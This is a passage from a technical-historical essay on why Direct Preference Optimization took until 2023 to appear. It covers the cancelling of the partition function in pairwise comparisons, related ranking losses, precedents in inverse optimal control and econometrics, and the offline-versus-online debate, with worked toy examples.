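Like the earlier uses of the formula in RLHF, all these methods start with a reward, or with features that serve as one, and use it to find the policy. Z matters in that direction because the policy has to be a proper distribution, and each group found a way to drop Z or estimate it. None of them needed to start with the policy and work out the reward.

For their sentiment experiment, Go and colleagues needed a reward that a model of human choice would justify. In an appendix, they imagined a person who picks among several texts with probabilities proportional to a score φ(x), and showed that the reward model fitted to such choices is r(x) = log φ(x). This model of choice extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. They then put the reward into the formula for the optimal policy, with β = 0.1, and trained towards the result. The paper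 therefore links choices to rewards and rewards to the optimal policy. Following those links backwards, from the policy to the choices, would have led to the DPO loss, but they had no reason to try because a classifier supplied the reward.

Z may still have stopped someone at a later point. A researcher who solved the equation for r would have found β log Z(x), an unknown quantity for every prompt, on the right-hand side, and might have given up before noticing that it cancels in a comparison of two responses. People rarely publish algebra that they abandon, so the lack of any record of this is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. But even this researcher would have needed only to put the result into the loss on comparisons, without computing Z.

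Later work supports the same conclusion. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* computes Z exactly. It starts from the equation already solved for the reward and transforms the reward so that Z becomes tractable. Replacing each response's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that it beats, spreads the rewards evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt. Z is then the average of e^(u/β) for u between 0 and 1, which is β(e^(1/β) − 1), or about 1.72 at β = 1. The calculation needs only introductory calculus and could have been done in 2019. It appeared in July 2025, two years after DPO had made the solved equation familiar and given people a reason to compute Z.

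The missing step was therefore solving the equation for r. Several groups had already learned to manage without computing Z, and DPO did not make it any easier to compute. These groups had no reason to express the reward as a function of the policy, because they already had a reward model, a classifier or a simulator to supply the reward.

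## Why comparisons in pairs remove the constant

Solving the optimal-policy formula for the reward leaves an unknown term, β log Z(x). This term cancels only if the training data depend on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Human comparisons depend on such differences, but most other training signals do not. A second possible explanation for the delay is therefore that many researchers who knew the formula had data for which inverting it would not have helped.

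### Rewards that differ only by prompt

Rafailov and colleagues formalize this cancellation by calling two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x). For example, adding 10 points to every answer to one question and subtracting 3 points from every answer to another gives an equivalent reward function.

The DPO paper's first lemma is that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the extra term f(x) multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(f(x)), which divides out. The second lemma is that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. The extra term multiplies π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) for every response by exp(f(x)/β), and their sum, Z(x), by the same factor, so it divides out again. In the toy case from the derivation, adding 10 to all three rewards makes the products 0.5,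 0.6 and 0.8 about 22,000 times larger, but the optimal probabilities are still 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421.

So the policy does not need the part of the reward that cannot be learned from comparisons. A theorem in the same paper shows that DPO can still represent every preference pattern that a separate reward model could. If the reference model gives every response some probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). We can find it by taking any reward in the class and subtracting that reward's own β log Z(x). The result is the only reward in the class whose partition function equals 1. In the toy case, the subtraction turns 0, 0.693 and 1.386 into −0.642, 0.051 and 0.744, and starting from 10, 10.693 and 11.386 gives the same three numbers.

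Rafailov and colleagues call the first lemma a well-known under-specification problem, and OpenAI had already had to set an arbitrary level for InstructGPT's reward scores. The new idea was to choose the level at which Z is known.

Z also cancels when people choose the best of more than two responses, as in OpenAI's best-of-four choices from 2019, or rank them all. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest, and so on. In the toy case, the probability of the ranking C, B, A is 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38. Using the ratios π*/π_ref for C, B and A, which are 4/1.9, 2/1.9 and 1/1.9, gives the same probability because 1.9 divides out at each step.

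### Scores and demonstrations

An absolute score leaves Z in place. Suppose a rater gives response C in the toy case its true reward, 1.386. The inverted equation then becomes 1.386 = ln(π(C)/0.2) + ln Z, which has two unknowns, π(C) and Z. A probability of 0.421 with Z = 1.9 satisfies it, but so does 0.8 with Z = 1. A thumbs-up has the same problem. If its probability is σ(r(x,y)), substituting the inverted equation for r(x,y) leaves β log Z(x) inside σ with nothing to cancel it.

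Later methods show what it takes to use scores anyway. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second network, V(x), to predict β log Z(x). They minimize the average of

(r(x,y) − V(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²

over both networks, and prove that the optimal policy and the true β log Z(x) are the only joint solution if the data cover every response that the reference model can produce. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) drops the extra network and estimates Z from several scored responses to each prompt. That can be a very poor estimate. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* calculates that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10^40 samples. Scores can therefore support a method like DPO, but only with extra machinery,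 and a value network is one of the parts of PPO that people were glad to lose.

With demonstrations, Z does cancel, but so does everything else that is new. Suppose an expert writes responses with the probabilities of π*, and we want to infer the expert's reward. The log-probability of a demonstration is

log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

Substituting β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x) for r(x,y) reduces the log-likelihood of a demonstration to log π(y|x). The reference model and β cancel, so maximizing this likelihood is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This result depends on treating a whole response as a single action, as the RLHF formula does. Anyone who tried the inversion on demonstrations of this kind, the usual data of inverse reinforcement learning, would have ended up with supervised fine-tuning, which is already the first stage of RLHF.

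This explains why the groups that used the optimal policy with a simulator, a classifier or features of a text in place of human choices had little motive to invert the formula. Their data didn't prevent them from doing so, because anyone with a scoring function can make a pair by scoring two responses to the same prompt and comparing the results. Rafailov and colleagues did this for their own sentiment experiment, sampling four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews and using a classifier's scores to make six pairs from each set of four. *REBEL* (2024) keeps the scores as numbers and trains the policy so that the difference between two implicit rewards matches the difference between two scores. Z cancels there too, without any human judgement or model of choice.

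### The laboratories that had comparisons

The main objection to this explanation is that the best-known RLHF groups had the data it required for years. OpenAI had comparisons of language-model outputs from 2019 on. Anthropic published a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues in 2022, each ending with two replies and a record of which one a person preferred. Neither organization had found DPO, but the Stanford team trained on comparisons from both in its main experiments.

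One possible reply is that these laboratories used comparisons at only one stage of their procedure. They trained the reward model on comparisons, then trained the policy on the reward model's scores, for which the inversion looks useless. The 2019 paper fits this account, since its formula for the optimal policy comes from the side experiment where a classifier supplied the reward.

But this reply changes the explanation, because the comparisons were there all along and the obstacle would then be the habit of treating RLHF as two separate problems. The reply also rests on how the papers are organized, which is weak evidence of what their authors considered. The need for comparisons helps to explain why researchers with simulators and classifiers missed DPO, but not why OpenAI did.

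### Ranking losses without a reward

Other researchers came close to this reparameterization by training models to make better outputs more probable than worse ones, but they did not connect those probabilities to a reward.

Machine translation had a method of this kind by 2011. In *Tuning as Ranking*, Hopkins and May tuned translation systems that scored each candidate by a weighted sum of features. They took pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence, used an automatic quality metric to decide which was better, and trained an ordinary classifier on the difference between their features. If a candidate's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, the difference between two scores is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, and the normalizing constant cancels as it does in DPO. In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho points to another precedent from 2011, in which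 Collobert, Weston and colleagues proposed pairwise ranking as an alternative to the usual log loss.

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced for text generation in 2019, lowers the probability of tokens that a model should avoid. Rafailov and colleagues tested a version for whole responses that raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. In its simplest form this loss has no minimum, because making the loser less probable always reduces it. The Stanford team knew this loss was close to their own method because Archit Sharma had written an early analysis connecting the two.

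Two methods from the spring of 2023 came closer. RRHF, by Yuan and colleagues, scores each response by its average log-probability per token and penalizes the model when a worse response scores higher than a better one. It also trains the model to imitate the best response. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), an earlier method that ranked a model's outputs by their similarity to a human-written text. They replaced similarity with human preference. For one comparison, the two losses are

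SLiC-HF: max(0, δ − [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)]) − λ log π(y_t|x)

DPO: log(1 + exp(−β[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))])).

Here δ is a margin by which the winner should lead, y_t is a target text such as a human-written summary, and λ sets how strongly the model should keep imitating such texts.

One variant, SLiC-HF-direct, trains on recorded human comparisons with no reward model and no sampling. Zhao and colleagues ran it on the same OpenAI summary comparisons that the Stanford team used for DPO. A separate ranking model ranked its summaries above human-written ones 83% of the time, up from 45% before this training. However, the summaries kept getting longer throughout training. A variant that first sampled new summaries and ranked them reached 86% without this problem. Human judges preferred summaries from a 770-million-parameter model trained this way to those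 from OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model, 66% to 34%. A ranking loss could therefore compete with PPO without any theory of rewards.

### What the reference ratio and the logistic form add

SLiC-HF trains the model until the winner is e^δ times as probable as the loser, whatever their starting probabilities. If the winner begins 100 times less probable and δ is 1, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's has to grow by a factor of 272. DPO trains for a change in this ratio relative to the reference model. If people choose the winner four times in five and β is 1, the ratio has to grow by a factor of four from any starting point. A smaller β requires a larger change, since the factor is 4^(1/β). Measuring from the reference model ties the DPO loss to the RLHF objective, which penalizes the policy for every departure from that model.

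Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out the reference model. They wanted to keep the policy close to its starting point, and imitating target texts did this without a second copy of the weights in memory. Earlier work on SLiC had also found that a KL penalty performed about the same. To them, the reference model was one of several ways to restrain training, and they would have needed the formula for the optimal policy to see it as part of the score.

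The logistic form makes the result depend on how strongly people prefer one response. Richemond and colleagues write DPO, SLiC and the later method IPO as functions of the same quantity, the preferred response's implicit reward minus the other's. SLiC-HF itself uses plain log-probabilities, so this shared formulation puts all three methods on DPO's scale. The table shows the difference in implicit reward that minimizes each loss for a single pair, depending on how often people choose the first response.

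| Share choosing the first response | Logistic loss (DPO) | Hinge loss (SLiC), margin 1 | Squared loss (IPO), target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 100% | no limit | 1 or more | 1 |

The logistic loss recovers the log odds of the preference, which are the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model, whereas the hinge loss does not distinguish a narrow majority from a near-unanimous one.

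It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters with several methods, including DPO and SLiC. DPO and an offline version of PPO did at least as well as SLiC and another simple method at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. Cho doubts that the derivation explains DPO's success at all. He reads the reference ratio as a margin that differs from pair to pair and considers it a strange way to restrain training, because it lets the new model keep the reference model's mistakes. He suspects that luck and careful tuning explain much of DPO's success.

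### Doing without Bradley–Terry

The cancellation does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model. Azar and colleagues dropped that model in 2023 with identity preference optimization (IPO), the source of the squared loss in the table. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), they argued that DPO overfits when people nearly always agree, which weakens the effect of the KL penalty. The bottom row of the table shows why: a unanimous preference implies an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs any finite penalty. IPO instead aims for a fixed gap. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes IPO as free of any preference model, but its loss still subtracts one log-ratio from another for the same prompt, so Z still cancels.

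*REBEL* does not need Bradley–Terry either, because it fits differences between numerical scores. What these methods share with DPO is the subtraction.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) also works without pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed it for responses labeled individually as good or bad, and based its loss on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. KTO subtracts a reference point from the implicit reward of a response. The reference point is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. For a single prompt, both terms contain the same β log Z(x), so the subtraction removes it, just as subtracting the reward of a rival response does in DPO. When Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into one good and one bad example, KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

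Richemond and colleagues object that KTO assumes the same Z for every prompt in a batch. In their own tests on models of up to 3 billion parameters, their method, which learns a value for each prompt, beat KTO.

A broader comparison favours losses that subtract one score from the other. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods, not including KTO, on the same data. All eight trained on winners and losers, but four (the pairwise methods) used the difference between the two scores, and four treated each score separately. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that adjusts for response length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had win rates of 26.8% to 28.3% with the pairwise methods, which include DPO and IPO, and 20.8% to 23.2% with the others. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model showed the same split, but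 a 3-billion-parameter Llama showed little difference. Two of the pairwise methods, SimPO and ORPO, use no reference model and did about as well as DPO. This suggests that the subtraction matters more for performance than the reference ratio.

They propose that the equivalence classes explain this. A loss that treats scores separately can push all the scores for a prompt up or down together, which uses some of the model's capacity without improving the ranking. A pairwise loss stays the same under such shifts.

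Because of that indifference, DPO can make a preferred response less probable. If the toy dataset compares only A and C, DPO requires π(C) to be 1.6 times π(A) but does not constrain π(B). Probabilities of 0.10 for A, 0.16 for C and 0.74 for B satisfy this requirement exactly, although C, the preferred response, was more probable under the reference model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* identifies this drift towards responses outside the data as a weakness of relative methods. On programming problems, where the share of tests passed is a natural absolute score, its method reached an average pass rate of 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for *REBEL*.

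Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, find a similar trade-off in theory. They assume each reward is the sum of a part worth learning and an arbitrary shift that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting two rewards for the same prompt removes the error caused by the shift but can make the estimate noisier. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, fitting the scores directly can work better if the shifts are small, while fitting differences works better if they are large.

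Comparisons were therefore the easiest data to use with the inversion, but other data could work too. Groups with simulators and classifiers could have learned a value for each prompt or subtracted one score from another, and the mathematics for both methods was available in 2019.

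## Separate research communities in control and language processing

Another explanation for the delay is that the people best able to invert the formula worked in a different field from those who could use the result. This argument has three premises. First, researchers in control (who design rules for steering robots and other systems) and in inverse reinforcement learning (who infer rewards from behaviour) knew how to recover a reward from a policy. Second, researchers training language models had the KL penalty and the pairs of responses to one prompt that make the inversion so useful. Third, few people read both literatures. If all three are true, DPO could not arrive until a team knew both fields.

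### Recovering costs from behaviour

The control literature contained the inversion by 2010. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, consider a system that, left alone, moves from state x to state x′ with probability p(x′|x). A controller can change these probabilities to any others, π(x′|x), but it pays the KL divergence between π and p, plus a cost q(x) for each state it visits. If p is the reference model and costs are negative rewards, this is the RLHF objective with β = 1, extended over many steps. The best controller is

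π*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / Σ p(x″|x) z(x″), with z(x) = exp(−v(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible next states x″, and v(x) is the lowest total cost the controller can expect from x onwards.

RLHF is the one-step case, in which the prompt is the starting state and each response is an end state. In the toy example from the derivation, costs of 1.386, 0.693 and 0 for A, B and C have the same gaps as the rewards and give z values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.125, 0.15 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum, 0.475, gives the familiar 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421.

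A controller's behaviour is usually weak evidence about its costs. A controller without a KL penalty always picks the lowest-cost option, whether that option is better by 0.1 or by 10. A controller with the penalty chooses randomly among its options, with probabilities that depend on the size of the gap. This is why Dvijotham and Todorov can state that the policy uniquely determines the cost and value functions. In a one-step problem, a constant for each starting state, log Z(x), remains unknown.

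Dvijotham and Todorov also wanted to avoid solving for the best policy, the step that DPO later removed from RLHF. Earlier inverse methods guessed a cost, computed the best policy for it, compared that policy with the expert's behaviour, then repeated this with a better guess. Dvijotham and Todorov considered this hopeless for complex physical systems. Their algorithm, OptV, instead fits v to an expert's observed moves by maximum likelihood, then calculates the costs from v with an explicit formula. They describe it as the first inverse method that never has to solve for the best policy. On simulated grids with obstacles, OptV was faster than three earlier methods at every size they tried. A maximum-entropy method from 2008 gave the same answer but took about 20 times as long.

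OptV still has to compute a normalizing constant, because the likelihood of each observed move includes the sum in the denominator of π*. On a grid, this sum has only one term for each neighbouring square, so Dvijotham and Todorov had no reason to get rid of it. They also could not have cancelled it with their data, which contained an expert's moves but no rejected alternatives.

### The same inversion in econometrics

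Economists had a closely related result even earlier. They study decisions people make repeatedly, such as when to replace a bus engine or whether to renew a patent, and try to infer the payoffs behind them. The standard method in the 1980s was to guess the payoffs, work backwards from the final period to find the best decision at every point, and repeat this for each new guess.

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, showed how to avoid most of this work. They proved that the differences in value between a person's options correspond one to one with the probabilities of choosing them. An economist can therefore estimate the probabilities from observed frequencies and calculate the differences in value from them. A later paper, *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*, calls this result an inversion theorem.

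One of their examples is a couple deciding each year whether to be sterilized. Each option's payoff includes a random part with an extreme-value distribution, which makes the difference in value between the two options equal to the log odds of choosing one over the other. If 80% of couples in some situation decide to wait, waiting is worth ln 4, or about 1.386, more than sterilization. This is the DPO inversion with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every option the same probability.

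Econometrics had the inversion thirty years before DPO, but it lacked a second decision-maker. In RLHF, a labeler and a policy both choose according to the same reward, so DPO can train the policy on the labeler's choices. Hotz and Miller wanted to infer people's payoffs from their observed choices, and had no policy to train.

Economists and AI researchers rarely cited each other's work on these problems, although the mathematics was nearly the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that the economists' extreme-value assumption and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning lead to the same choice rule. Stefano Ermon, who later co-wrote the DPO paper, was one of the people who connected the two fields. In *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences* (2015), he and his colleagues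 proved that the economists' models include the maximum-entropy model as a special case. They used the models to infer what herders in Ethiopia look for when they move their animals.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

Ermon was also the last author of a paper that made the inversion practical with neural networks. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, wanted to train an agent to imitate an expert. The usual approach trained a reward network and a policy against each other, which was often unstable. They replaced both with a single Q-function. Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, counting a bonus for keeping the policy random. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), and the reward is

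r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)),

where s′ is the next state and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Subtracting the value of what comes next from the total leaves the reward for the current step. One network therefore represents both a policy and a reward, much as a language model does in DPO. Garg and colleagues found that the rewards they recovered correlated strongly with the true ones. They trained on demonstrations, however, which for single responses to a prompt lead back to plain imitation.

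Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, used comparisons instead. They too worked at Stanford, and they released their paper in May 2023, shortly before DPO. They thank Divyansh Garg and Chris Cundy, two of the authors of IQ-Learn, for discussions. Their data were pairs of clips of a simulated robot, with a label for the better clip. Hejna and Sadigh applied the Bradley–Terry model to the clips' total rewards, replaced every reward with an expression in Q and V, then trained the Q-function on the labels. They also penalized departures from the policy that had generated the data, which made the value function

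V(s) = α log E[exp(Q(s,a)/α)],

where the average is over that policy's actions and α is the price of departing from it. With a single step, this is α log Z.

The researchers could not cancel the value function V because the clips being compared start in and pass through different states. They had to train a second network to estimate V, and they obtained the final policy by weighted regression. The method eliminated only the reward network. It matched or beat the researchers' own two-stage baseline on six of eight robotics tasks, using 100 or 500 human comparisons per task.

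Hejna and Sadigh came closer to DPO than anyone else in control research. They had the inversion, the Bradley–Terry loss and the KL penalty. They also remark that reward models for language are massive, which makes a method without one "more attractive", and they list language models as a direction for future work.

A later version of their paper describes DPO as "just an instantiation of IPL", their own method, "for contextual bandits", which are one-step problems. The two methods have the same optimal policy in that case, but so does ordinary RLHF. With only one step, there is no future reward to add, so Q is simply the reward. The algorithm they published in May would therefore fit an ordinary reward model to the comparisons and train a policy on its scores by weighted regression. To get DPO, Q must also be replaced with the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model. The later version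 makes that substitution, but it appeared after DPO was already public.

### Clips that start in different places

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, which seems to confine it to language models and similar problems. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, October 2023) removed this restriction by assuming that people compare clips by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best behaviour, rather than by the reward collected. Knox and colleagues had proposed this assumption in 2022.

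Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. In one clip it moves towards the goal without arriving, and in another it moves away. Both clips have a total reward of 0, so under the usual model people would choose between them at random. The clip in which it moves towards the goal has less regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

Negative regret is the advantage of an action, A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s). When the objective includes an entropy bonus with weight α, Ziebart had shown in 2010 that

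A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s).

This equation has no partition function because subtracting V* removes it. In the version with a reference model, the advantage is the implicit reward of the optimal policy. If people judge clips by their advantages, each judgement already includes the correction for the clip's starting state, so the two clips no longer need to start in the same state. The loss compares the sums of the policy's log-probabilities over the two clips, with later steps discounted. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which both clips are one step long and start in the same state.

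In simulated robot tasks with labels generated from regret, the method usually beat a two-stage baseline. When learning from images, it ran 1.6 times faster with about a quarter of the parameters. Results with human labels were mixed. The method scored 109 to the baseline's 89 on one locomotion dataset, but 48 to 72 on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the second dataset's labels do not follow the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance.

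This method weakens one explanation for why control researchers did not derive DPO earlier. Different starting points prevented the derivation in the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, but a model of human judgement based on regret would have solved that problem, and Ziebart's equation was already seven years old. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues had even used a measure conceptually close to regret, the distance from a target policy.

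### The team behind DPO

The DPO paper's three supervising authors had expertise in both control and language processing between them, as one would expect if the separation of the two fields had delayed the method. Christopher Manning is a leading researcher in natural language processing, and Chelsea Finn works mainly on robot learning. The third, Ermon, had co-written IQ-Learn, the 2015 paper on herders, a 2016 paper on a method for imitating experts, and a 2021 paper on when behaviour identifies a reward, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists in its bibliography. He also co-wrote *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) with Garg and Hejna, and Hejna and Sadigh took their penalized objective from that paper.

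The paper's statement of contributions credits the three junior authors, listed as equal contributors, with the central steps. Rafael Rafailov derived the objective and proved its theoretical properties. Archit Sharma, who had suggested weighted regression, wrote the first analysis connecting it to DPO. Eric Mitchell wrote the first implementation, ran the first experiments and trained the larger models for summarization and dialogue.

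Weighted regression came from robot control, but it is less certain where Rafailov's starting point, autoregressive reward models, came from. These models' token-by-token scores resemble a Q-function or an advantage, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. A group that had worked on IQ-Learn would find that idea natural. But the statement does not mention inverse reinforcement learning, and it describes the supervisors only as having jointly "suggested ideas and experiments". It is reasonable to guess that Ermon's earlier work led to the derivation, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

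### How far apart the fields were

The table compares the works cited in the DPO paper with those cited in the later version of *Inverse Preference Learning*, as a rough measure of how separate the two communities were.

| Earlier work | Cited in *Inverse Preference Learning* | Cited in the DPO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 (robots and Atari) | yes | yes |
| Peng and colleagues, 2019 (weighted regression) | yes | yes |
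| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 (summarization) | yes | yes |
| Ziebart, 2010 (maximum causal entropy) | yes | no |
| Garg and colleagues, 2021 (inverse Q-functions) | yes | no |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 (RLHF with the optimal policy) | no | yes |
| Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022 (the optimum as a target) | no | yes |
| Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010 (inverse control) | no | no |
| Hotz and Miller, 1993 (econometrics) | no | no |

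Two Stanford teams worked on nearly the same idea in the same month. They drew on the same literature on human preferences but took their formulas for the optimal policy from different traditions, and neither cited the oldest versions of the inversion. This pattern fits the argument, but two papers are a tiny sample, and a missing citation does not prove that a team was unaware of the work. The DPO paper, for example, does not cite IQ-Learn, although Ermon was an author of both.

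The history of RLHF is harder to reconcile with the idea of separate communities. OpenAI's InstructGPT team included researchers who had studied control. John Schulman was the first author of the PPO paper, and Paul Christiano and Jan Leike had trained robots from comparisons in 2017. In the same year, Jaques and colleagues brought KL-penalized control into sequence models, and in 2020 they used it to train dialogue systems on recorded conversations. Korbak and colleagues cited the literature on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as computing a posterior distribution. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as a convergence of two lines of research, one on training language models by reinforcement learning and one on learning from human preferences.

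Defenders of the argument can reply that Jaques and colleagues and the OpenAI team brought over only half of what control researchers knew. They used control theory to get from a reward to a policy, while recovering rewards from policies was studied in inverse reinforcement learning, a smaller specialty. This reply has some force, but it implies that the gap between the communities was very narrow. The relation between Q-functions and the best policy was standard material in reinforcement learning by 2017, and anyone who knew it could have inverted it with one line of algebra.

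A bigger problem for the argument is that control researchers could have combined KL-penalized inversion with learning from comparisons without reading about language models. They had the first from 2010 and had been doing the second since at least 2012. Yet no one seems to have put the inverse formula into the Bradley–Terry loss until Hejna and Sadigh did in 2023. By their account, researchers had spent the preceding years building better reward models, with meta-learning, data augmentation or transformers, and then passing the results to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Control researchers were treating the reward and the policy as separate problems, the same habit that had kept language researchers from finding DPO.

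Control researchers, who knew the inversion best, also had less to gain from it. In a robot task with many steps, the inversion removes the reward network but still requires a value function, as *Inverse Preference Learning* shows. With a language model and two responses to one prompt, it removes the reward network, the value network and the need to generate text during training. Language researchers therefore had the most to gain, but they had not been taught to look for the inversion. In this form the argument is plausible, and it explains better than the partition function or the lack of comparisons why the result came from Stanford, where Ermon, Finn and Manning could supervise the same project.

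The separation between the two communities explains the date much less well. IQ-Learn came out of Stanford in 2021, a leading language group worked on the same campus, and OpenAI's summary comparisons were free to download. About two years passed before anyone there combined them, and then two teams did closely related work within the same month. The teams' shared colleagues may account for some of that coincidence, but they had been at Stanford throughout, so they do little to explain why the work came in 2023.

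## The belief that training needs fresh samples from the model

Someone who knew the formula and had the comparisons might still have ignored an offline loss because they expected it to work badly. Offline training, as in the original form of DPO, uses a fixed set of responses. In online training, as in PPO, the current policy keeps generating new responses, and a reward model or a person judges them. If RLHF researchers were convinced that a language model must learn from its own fresh samples, they had little reason to derive a loss that didn't use them.

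The claim that RLHF needs online sampling could mean that an offline loss has the wrong optimum, so that even perfect training would produce a bad policy, or that the optimum is right but training on old responses ends up further from it than training on fresh ones. The first would have been a mathematical reason to dismiss DPO in advance, but the second is an empirical claim that nobody could test for DPO before DPO existed.

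### What a fixed dataset leaves open

As the toy dataset that compared only A and C showed, DPO does not constrain the probability of a response that is missing from the comparisons. The danger is clearest when people compare only A and B, and C is nonsense nobody has looked at. If the reference probabilities are the usual ones, β = 1, and people choose B over A two times in three, the DPO loss is lowest whenever π(B) is 1.2 times π(A), whatever the probability of C.

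| Response | π_ref | True exp(r) | Optimal policy | Another policy with the same DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.446 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.536 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.89 |

The policy in the last column writes nonsense 89% of the time, yet it fits the comparisons perfectly.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use a similar case to argue that DPO has a flaw that RLHF lacks. They prove that every policy an ideal PPO run could produce also minimizes the DPO loss, then give an example where other policies minimize it too. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C a probability of zero, and the only data point is that A beat B. A policy that puts 0.1 on A and 0.9 on C minimizes the DPO loss. RLHF can't produce that policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a finite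 factor, so C's probability stays at zero.

Their example depends on that zero. A language model's output layer gives every token a nonzero probability, and then RLHF has the same gap as DPO, because a reward model trained only on A and B can give C any score. If its exp(r) for C is 44.5, the products for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.6 and 8.9, which add up to 10, and the "optimal" policy is exactly the bad one in the table. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions, and training is exact, RLHF and DPO have the same optima no matter which responses the dataset covers.

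So the claim that an offline loss has the wrong optimum is mistaken, or at least it applies to the reward model too. The methods differ in how they handle C. In RLHF, the reward model's score for C is a guess, but the policy also samples C during training and incurs a KL penalty if it makes C more likely. With a neutral score of exp(r) = 1, the best probability for C is 0.2/1.3, or 0.154, a little below where it started. In DPO, the loss doesn't include C, so C's probability changes only as a side effect of updates on A and B.

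Xu and colleagues observed this in a small simulation with eight prompts, eight possible responses to each, and few comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored such responses too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from shifting toward them.

### What the laboratories reported before DPO

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported gains from online data before 2023, but they were mostly discussing where the human labels came from, not whether training needs fresh samples from the model.

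Ziegler and colleagues collected labels both online and offline. In the online version, labelers kept judging samples from the current policy while it trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. In the offline version, labelers judged only samples from the original model. PPO sampled from the current policy in both versions. The researchers worried that a policy far from its starting point would produce text unlike any the reward model had been trained on.

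Labelers preferred the model trained with online labels on summaries of Reddit posts, where each version had 60,000 labels. The paper's introduction puts that preference at 71%, but its table of results puts it at 64%. The figure was 65% on news articles, and labelers had almost no preference on the two style tasks, at 50% and 52%. Online collection was also difficult to run. A bug in the labeling, the reward model or the policy training broke the whole process, and bad labels could reach the reward model before anyone noticed the labeler producing them. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they should collect labels in batches.

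A year later, Stiennon and colleagues moved "entirely to the offline setting". They sent out large batches of comparisons, retrained on everything collected so far, and kept PPO. They also found that optimizing harder against the reward model first improved the summaries and then made them worse by the labelers' standards, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

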